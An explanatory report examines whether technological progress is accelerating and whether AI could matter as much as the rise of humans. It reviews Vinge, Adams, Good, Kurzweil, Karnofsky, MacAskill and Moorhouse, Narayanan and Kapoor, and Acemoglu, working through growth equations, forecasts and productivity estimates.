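# Whether Technological Change Is Accelerating and Whether AI Could Matter as Much as the Rise of Humans

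## The two claims and the terms they need

The technological singularity is the idea that technology is advancing ever faster and will soon change human life so deeply that earlier history gives little guide to what follows. Its best-known statement dates from March 1993, when Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, began with two claims, that the acceleration of technological progress had been the central feature of the century and that the world was close to a "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". The cause would be the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge thought such intelligence might arise in computers alone, in large networks together with their users, in people very closely linked to machines, or in people whose brains had been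 improved through biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. The acceleration claim is about the speed of technological change, and we can test it against the historical record. The turning-point claim is about the size of one coming change, which today nearly always means artificial intelligence (AI).

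Progress could accelerate without a turning point if, for example, new machines, drugs and materials arrived at a higher percentage rate every decade but people still did all the inventing. Vinge thought a world without superhuman minds would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The turning point could also come without acceleration. Computing power that grows by the same percentage every year will eventually pass any fixed threshold, including the one above which machines out-think people, if there is one. Vinge dated the event this way, by extending the progress of computer hardware, which he described as an "amazingly steady curve".

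The claims are linked in only one direction, from the turning point to acceleration. Vinge expected progress to become much faster if smarter-than-human machines took over research, with each generation building a smarter one in less time. A graph of the last two centuries cannot confirm or refute that forecast, because no such machines were doing research then.

### From Henry Adams to Vinge

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea back to the American historian Henry Adams. They also argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about how technology changes over long periods than about AI itself. Adams is a good illustration because he wrote about technological change before AI existed.

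Adams (1904), in *A Law of Acceleration*, measured progress by the useful power the world drew from coal, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought near enough. But doubling every ten years is constant growth of about 7% a year, so the coal figures show no rise in the growth rate. Adams assumed the acceleration by supposing that growth had been slower in earlier centuries, for which he had no comparable series. He suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, for the eighteenth century, and remarked that the exact period mattered little until one admitted the acceleration itself.

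Five years later Adams turned the law into a forecast, in the essay that closes *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He proposed that human thought passes through phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years gave way to a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, then an Ethereal Phase of about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another century, the limit would come in about 2025. But the result depends on the unit of time. In months, the Mechanical Phase lasts 3,600, and the square root of that is 60, so the Electric Phase would last five years instead of about seventeen and a half. Adams did not insist on the formula, and invited physicists to find a better one. He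 was also unsure what would follow the limit, though he thought it might be an indefinitely long stationary period.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In an obituary, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form (Ulam 1958, *John von Neumann*). That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge also noticed this, and took von Neumann to mean normal progress. Von Neumann published a different worry in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, where he argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had run out of geographical and political room to expand, which made it dangerous but did not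 stop it.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

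Good's argument does not depend on any claim about history. It would be just as strong or weak if coal output had been flat since 1840. But it does not establish how much better a machine's successor would be, or how soon it would arrive, and later writers have worked on this gap ever since. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may become very slow.

Vinge combined von Neumann's word, "singularity", with Good's mechanism, and the word has been ambiguous ever since. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, separated three schools of thought that use it. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the singularity, he linked accelerating change to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the intelligence explosion to Good, and the "event horizon" to Vinge. The event horizon is the point past which nobody can predict the future, because nobody can outguess a mind smarter than their own. Yudkowsky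 argued that the three ideas are logically distinct and that their strong forms conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, requires a prediction that the event horizon rules out. It also requires assuming that the smarter machines would not change the pace of the trend, which contradicts the intelligence explosion.

### Rising levels and rising growth rates

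Most of the confusion about acceleration comes from mixing up how large something is with how fast it grows in percentage terms. A single equation keeps them apart. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out as the common starting point of recent models:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity we are measuring, dA/dt is how much A gains per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly the current level of A affects its growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is kA^(r−1).

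When r = 1, the growth rate is constant at k, so every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, which Adams found in coal. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is hyperbolic growth.

When r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 200 years, so the formula reaches infinity 200 years after the start. The table compares this with exponential growth that has the same first doubling time.

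| Years from start | Level, r = 1 | Growth rate per year, r = 1 | Level, r = 2 | Growth rate per year, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.69% | 1.3 | 0.67% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.69% | 2 | 1% |
| 150 | 2.8 | 0.69% | 4 | 2% |
| 175 | 3.4 | 0.69% | 8 | 4% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.69% | infinite | infinite |

The two curves nearly coincide for the first hundred years, so it would be hard to tell them apart using rough data from that century. The date of infinity is also very sensitive to r. With r = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, so if the first doubling takes 100 years, the curve reaches infinity after nearly 1,500 years.

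In what follows, acceleration means a rise in the growth rate, as in the last column of the table. Everyday usage is looser. An economy that grows at a steady 2% a year adds 2 units when its size is 100 and 20 units when its size is 1,000, so its yearly gains get bigger although its growth rate stays the same. Gains can even get bigger while the growth rate falls. A quantity that runs 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 gains 3, 5, 7 and then 9, while its percentage growth drops from 300% to 56%. A physicist would call that acceleration. Someone who feels that each decade brings more novelty than the last may be right, but the growth rate could be rising, steady or falling.

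In mathematics, the date at which a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity is a singularity. Futurists use the word for a change so large that prediction fails beyond it, and neither guarantees the other. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes a real quantity will become infinite. The usual view is that a hyperbola might describe part of the path well, perhaps across a huge range of capability, before some limit flattens the curve. Growth can also accelerate forever without a mathematical singularity. If dA/dt equals A times its logarithm, the growth rate rises without end, but A is finite at every date.

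### What to measure

A in the equation can stand for different things, and much of the dispute about acceleration is over what it should measure. People have used four kinds of measure. Some count inventions, using lists of historical milestones or patents. Economists more often look at output, which for the whole planet is gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. A narrower measure is productivity, usually measured as total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of growth in labour and capital. Economists treat it as a rough gauge of technical progress. The newest measure is AI capability, based on scores on standard tests or on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

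These measures can change at different rates. Output can grow faster because population does, even if the average person invents no more than before. An AI can become ten times better at tasks that make up a tiny share of the economy, with hardly any effect on gross world product. The choice of unit matters even within one measure. Adams's ten-year doubling was for the power people got from coal, and engines in 1900 got three or four times as much power from a ton as engines in 1840. The tonnage itself doubled only every fourteen or fifteen years.

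AI capability is the hardest of the four to measure. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what A should represent in a model of an intelligence explosion, because researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. Test scores are a poor substitute because they cannot exceed 100%, so they must level off however fast the underlying ability is rising. Several recent models avoid this problem by defining A as efficiency, meaning how much work AI can do on a given stock of chips. As Ord points out, such a model describes an explosion in the supply of labour. The machines could become vastly more numerous without any of them becoming more intelligent.

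### How large a change

The turning-point claim needs a scale of its own. The most widely used threshold comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

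- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as a tool of surveillance or as an autonomous weapon.

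Karnofsky cared about effects on the world, so his definition doesn't require an AI to be conscious or to resemble a human mind. An AI could qualify while lacking many human abilities, as long as it was good enough at something important enough. That makes the term broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Usage has since changed, and *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes that some people apply "transformative AI" to change on the scale of electricity and others to something far more drastic. This report uses the term in Karnofsky's sense, which is the more drastic one.

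Nate Silver, the American statistician and forecaster, offers a finer scale in his book *On the Edge*. His Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by their impact on society. It borrows two features from the earthquake scale: each step up means ten times the impact, and higher levels are rarer. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's descriptions in full in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The one-line examples below come from a survey of expert opinion, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On average, the experts surveyed gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040.

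| Level | Technology of the ... | Example in the survey | Silver's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | decade | credit cards | credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | century | electricity | automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | millennium | agriculture | fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | epoch | the rise of humans | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

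Placements on the scale are judgments. Nobody can measure whether the printing press had ten times the impact of the car, and Mowshowitz disputes several placements, including Silver's ranking of the blockchain above the microwave oven. But the scale does show how far apart two people can be when both call AI revolutionary. An AI as important as electricity would be at level 8, two levels and nominally a factor of a hundred below Vinge's comparison. An AI as important as farming would be transformative by Karnofsky's definition but at level 9, one level below Vinge's comparison. Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine a level 9 AI that does not soon lead to a level 10 one.

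Level 10 and Vinge's sentence are also both ambiguous about which stage of human history they refer to. Silver ties Level 10 to humans becoming the dominant species and beginning to reshape the planet, over roughly the past twelve thousand years, and explicitly not to the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Vinge was referring to an earlier change. He wrote that animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to open a similar gap over humans.

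## The case that AI will be a turning point on the scale of human origins

People who expect AI to matter as much as the rise of humans make two different arguments. Some think technology has been accelerating for thousands of years, or even since life began, and that AI is the next stage. Others think AI would break the trend, whatever it has been, because intelligence produces technology and the supply of intelligence would no longer depend on the number of people. Evidence that progress has been steady or slowing since 1970 would seriously weaken the first argument but barely affect the second.

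### AI as the next stage of a long acceleration

The best-known defender of the first version is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked on AI for more than sixty years. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described a process with four steps:

1. People use the tools from one stage to make the tools of the next. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones, so each round goes faster.
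2. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on developing it, which speeds it up again.
3. Any single method follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits.
4. Engineers then switch to a new method, which has its own S-curve. Joined together, the S-curves make one long exponential, and because of the first two steps each curve is steeper than the one before.

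Kurzweil's main example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. They used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth method. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

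He also gave a small mathematical model in which computing power per dollar is proportional to our knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. These two assumptions alone give exponential growth. In the model, spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself rises, which is acceleration in the strict sense, although the curve never reaches infinity. The model assumes that a dollar spent on computing buys the same percentage gain in knowledge however much people already know. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, the acceleration weakens or disappears.

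Kurzweil then extended the law from computing to technology as a whole. He claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This total assumes that progress throughout each decade occurs at the rate reached at its end, so the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and so on. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. A bigger problem is that overall progress has no unit of measurement. Kurzweil used the time between major breakthroughs, so his claim is only as reliable as the lists of historical milestones behind it.

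Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) makes a narrower claim. It applies the law to information technologies, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. By then, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. In a Science Friday interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and put the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion times, which works out to one doubling about every eighteen months. A straight line on a logarithmic graph means a constant growth rate, so his best evidence now shows very fast exponential growth with little or no acceleration.

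This weakens his law more than his forecasts. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he based most of his predictions on this one graph, by estimating how much computing a human mind needs and reading off the date. That method requires only a steady exponential. The estimate can also be rough, because at one doubling every sixteen months, a tenfold error moves the date by only four or five years.

Getting from computing power to intelligence is the harder step. Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that hardware was not enough, and thought the human brain was the most promising source of the software. He expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would scan it from inside. The AI systems that now write essays and computer code came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without brain scans. His method of forecasting has therefore held up better than his account of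 how the machines would be built.

In September 2026, Kurzweil still expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045, according to a Hungarian news report, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). To pass the test, an AI must converse in writing so well that judges take it for a person. He uses "Singularity" as a metaphor for a change too deep for our present intelligence to grasp, and says it does not mean that anything becomes infinite. In that change, he expects people to merge with computers by connecting their brains to them, which would extend their minds millions of times over.

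He also ranks this merger alongside human origins. In his history of the universe, brains appear in the third of six epochs, humans and their technology in the fourth, and the merger in the fifth. Evolution added about one cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, so he thinks a mind that could grow at the pace of computing would be a new stage of the same kind.

The law's weakest point is the switch from one method to the next. Critics compare exponential trends to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on accumulated knowledge and human ingenuity, and that these will not run out this century. But computing had switched methods only about four times when he wrote, and past success doesn't guarantee that the next method will exist or arrive on time.

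### AI as a break with the trend

The second version depends only on Vinge's point that smarter-than-human machines would speed up research, not on a law of history. Karnofsky developed the idea in a series of essays, which he summarises in *The "most important century" blog post series*.

Karnofsky thinks a feedback loop operated for most of economic history. More resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more resources. The loop stopped a couple of centuries ago, when population growth began to level off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers would restart it, because people could spend extra resources on running more AIs. Karnofsky calls such a system PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He adds that in standard growth models that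 include full automation of innovation, productivity goes to infinity this century, a mathematical singularity.

Karnofsky uses "most important" to mean lasting influence as well as rapid change. He thinks the technology that follows could create stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, so people alive now might influence everything that comes later. In *The Most Important Century*, his introduction to the series, he says it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad.

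### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse quantify this version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by comparing the growth of the human and AI research workforces. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, and they assume 4%. For AI, they combine two trends from early 2025: the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many equally capable AIs to run each year as the year before.

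If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, its annual growth rate is 2,400%, or 600 times the 4% rate for human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 600 in their calculations and "more than 500x" in their opening summary of the argument. Both figures compare annual percentages. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, because AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every eighteen years. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people, few would notice, but at 25-fold growth it would match them a little over two years later and do 25 times as much a year after that.

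The point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers is what they call parity. They thought it likely within two decades, and possible within a few years. The "century in a decade" begins soon after parity, so it is not a forecast for 2025 to 2035. They give two scenarios for the ten years that follow:

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
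| Computing power for training | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort, total over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

Ten million times the effort will not bring ten million times the progress. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and ideas get harder to find as a field matures. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard equation:

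growth rate of technology = αS^λ A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so doubling the effort raises the speed of progress by only 68%. They set β at 2.4, so each doubling of technology makes progress about five times slower unless effort rises to compensate. With these values, 4% annual growth in effort raises total factor productivity by 1.25% a year, which is close to the historical record.

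Progress at ten times that speed requires effort to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year. Over a decade this multiplies effort by roughly 600. The conservative scenario multiplies it by ten million, which in the equation produces more than 300 years of progress in ten years. They then raise the requirement to 10,000 times, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the conservative scenario still exceeds it a thousandfold. (One passage gives the conservative figure as ten billion, but their table has ten million.)

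### What the forecast rests on

The arithmetic is sound, so the forecast stands or falls on its premises. There are five main ones:

- AI becomes able to do nearly all the thinking involved in research, including choosing directions and working on problems for months.
- AI research effort keeps growing several-fold a year for a decade after that.
- Extra thinking keeps producing extra technology, even after effort has risen a millionfold.
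- Experiments, equipment and physical labour do not hold everything back.
- Nobody enforces an agreement to slow down.

The conservative scenario doesn't require I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, so continued growth in AI effort is easier to defend than it may look. MacAskill and Moorhouse give only about even odds that AI would improve its own software at an accelerating pace, and they note that most feedback loops of this kind peter out. For example, the first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959, presumably helped Xerox's staff design better photocopiers, but no runaway improvement followed.

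The premise about extra thinking is much shakier. The values of λ and β come from research since 1930, when the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, and the forecast extrapolates them to a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for experiments that must happen one after another. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about thirteen times faster, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear". One change to the equation can therefore remove nearly all of the forecast's apparent thousandfold margin, and there is little evidence for choosing between the two versions.

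Proponents of the forecast argue that physical limits would not slow research as much as they do now. With so much thinking available, AI could design each experiment extremely well, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Proponents also treat a century of progress as an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for none in medicine and particle physics. This makes the forecast easier to meet but less impressive, because a decade of astonishing mathematics with no new medicines would change most people's lives far less than the century from 1925 to 2025 did.

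Physical limits would also loosen if robots could do manual work. Factories could then build more factories and robots with little human labour, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output might double every few years or even months. They expect this "industrial explosion", as they call it, to start slowly because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of progress in a decade by imagining the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the first Moon landing less than four years later. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think at their usual speed, so governments have a tenth of the time for every decision.

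That would be an upheaval, but a century's worth of ordinary technology is still well short of the rise of humans. The larger comparison depends on AI replacing humans as the main source of new ideas on Earth. In their scenarios, AI soon does more research than all human researchers, then more than all 8 billion people could do, and the amount keeps doubling. The closest precedent for that change would be the gap that opened between humans and other apes.

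### Why growth cannot continue as it is

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that the world economy can't keep growing at its present rate for long, although many people dismiss the prospect of radical change because growth has been a few percent a year for as long as anyone can remember. At 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3×10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Farming is older than 8,200 years, so the present growth rate must be a brief phase even by the standards of human history.

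The obvious objection is that value doesn't have to use up atoms, since a better song needs no more matter than a worse one. Karnofsky answers this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with extremely generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who spends a whole year in that state. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level of value in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later it would require something 20 billion times better. He accepts that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible, but it leaves little reason to expect it. Even *This can go on pt 1*, a reply to the original essay, agrees that 2% growth for 8,200 years is unrealistically high.

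The argument shows that growth must eventually stop or change, but it gives very little indication of when. Growth of 2% could continue for another thousand years, multiplying output about 400 million times, without getting anywhere near the limit. Growth could also fade so gradually that no generation noticed.

The direction growth will take is equally uncertain. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possible endings. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely, because growth has sped up over the very long run. This argument relies on estimates of ancient output, not on the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. Faster growth would reach that limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep growing for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20.

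The calculation refutes the assumption that steady growth is normal and permanent, but it doesn't make explosive growth likely this century. Two hundred years of steady growth is short compared with the history of farming, but it is a long record for forecasting the next thirty years. Karnofsky needs his separate argument about AI to conclude that this is the most important century and not just an unusual era, and he says that the growth argument is not based on detailed reasoning about AI.

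### Sam Altman in December 2026

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). He was using the term in the futurists' sense. He said that as models become much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what they can do or how quickly. His examples of what might follow included nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold.

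Altman sees AI systems before they are released, but he also sells AI, and the remarks Sanders reports include no measurement that anyone could check. Altman also called for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because he was not very confident that unlimited self-improvement would go well for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that no such limits exist. If governments imposed them, a century of progress could take much longer than a decade, even if the rest of their forecast were right.

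## The case that AI is a large but ordinary technology

Most leading sceptics expect AI to matter a great deal. They compare it with electricity or the industrial revolution, and think it will change the economy over decades as firms and people learn to use it. They doubt that smarter machines would bring sudden change. Some economists go further and argue that AI will add only a little to growth even if it keeps improving quickly.

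### Four stages with separate speeds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the path from research to social effects into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products that people and businesses can use. The last stage is adoption, which they split in two in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Individuals have to learn to use a product, which is slow but fairly predictable. Organisations, laws and professional rules also have to change, which is much harder to predict because many people must act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost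 of not modernising it.

Each stage has its own speed limits, so a breakthrough in the lab doesn't remove the delays that come after it. In the standard example, factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity, because owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

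In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) applied the same reasoning to software engineering. Engineers decide what to build, then write and debug the code, then deliver it. Delivery includes testing the code, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility when it fails. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the job before AI. Even if AI made that third instant, each engineer would get only 50% more work done if the other two parts took as long as before. Narayanan thinks those parts are growing, because more code means more to specify and check.

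Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, and then a firm can safely hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, three times in ten, which makes it almost useless without supervision. Standard tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

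Some barriers do fall quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. They use this to show that having access to a technology is different from using it. But they also report that use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. In that case the delay came from the product's design, and one update removed most of it.

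Medicine is a better example for their side. Testing a new treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and nobody can shorten that just by thinking harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade can come true only if such delays do not hold everything back.

### Why intelligence may not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about superintelligence are wrong to focus on intelligence. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and intelligence is only one source of it. An AI that has worked out the best treatment for a disease still needs a laboratory to make the drug, patients to test it on and a regulator to approve it.

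Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a surprising number of tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Weather, for example, is chaotic, so a superintelligence could not forecast it precisely a year ahead. They think people are already close to the limit on many of these tasks. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two of them, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so we have no reason to think we are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that training, data and tools, not biology, set the limits of human ability. Narayanan says we are superintelligent compared with someone from the ancient world, although our brains are no better.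 He sees AI as another such tool, so he compares AI acting alone with people who use AI.

That is a good account of the last few thousand years, when human biology hardly changed. It is much weaker against Vinge's comparison between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee with a library and a laboratory would not become a scientist, because its brain limits what it can learn from them. We can't infer from differences among humans whether AI will open a gap of that kind. The weather example shows only that some tasks have a ceiling. An AI could gain a great deal of power from tasks without one, such as designing better machines or doing ordinary engineering faster and more cheaply than anyone else.

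### How much "normal" concedes

Narayanan said in July 2026 that AI is a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution". Karnofsky used the same scale to define transformative AI, so he and Narayanan could agree on the size of the change and still disagree about its speed. Narayanan also accepts one version of the claim that artificial general intelligence is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy without further improvement, once people have spent a couple of decades removing the obstacles to using them. But he and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, an idea much closer to what Vinge meant by a change comparable to the rise of humans.

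Their position on self-improving AI has shifted. In 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that it would not lead to superintelligence because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI systems themselves. But they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, possibly from recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation whose first listed question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, even if AI capabilities keep improving quickly.

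The exception they allow is close to the event that Good and Vinge predicted. Narayanan could therefore be right about AI up to that event and Vinge right about what follows, unless the bottlenecks outside the AI itself are as hard to remove as Narayanan expects.

Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim is that AI has effects when people use it, and that many steps come between a new ability and those effects. They call this claim very weak and say many readers find it almost tautological. The dispute is over how long those steps take, which the framework alone cannot settle. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from 2026, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This objection seems right. The rise of humans was also very gradual for most of its course, so a slow start is compatible with either view.

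### Acemoglu's formula and its rivals

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put a number on the modest view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His formula is

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

If typing letters makes up 1% of the economy's costs and a machine halves the cost of typing, the economy can produce the same output for 0.5% less. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the figures Acemoglu used for AI:

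1. Tasks worth 20% of GDP are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI cuts labour costs in the affected tasks by 27%.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of those tasks, so total costs fall by 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. At the historical rate of about 1.25% a year, productivity rises by 0.66% in six or seven months. Acemoglu considered the 0.66% estimate too high because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. His adjusted estimate was below 0.53%.

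The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

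Aghion and Bunel's inputs are about 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's, which together make their estimate roughly ten times as large. Because the inputs are multiplied, being somewhat more optimistic about each one leads to a far higher total. Korinek and colleagues (2026), whose scenarios Anthropic published, used a similar formula with slightly different definitions. They got gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over the six years to 2030 in their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. Their modest result is nearly the same as Acemoglu's, but it arrives four years sooner.

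Acemoglu's inputs now look dated. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision, which covers tasks such as inspecting products by camera, and applied it to AI in general. The 27% is the average result of two early experiments, one on customer support and one on professional writing. Neither tested AI that could work alone for hours. His result is best read as an estimate of what the AI of about 2023 would do if it spread at a moderate pace.

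The formula also counts only savings on tasks that people already do, so it omits new products and faster research. Acemoglu knew that AI might change how science works, but thought large effects of that kind were unlikely within ten years. Even if AI could do every task in the economy and cut labour costs to zero, the formula with Aghion and Bunel's labour share would give a gain of only 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. Explosive growth means about 30% a year. Because the formula rules out explosive growth from the start, a small estimate from it is not evidence against such growth.

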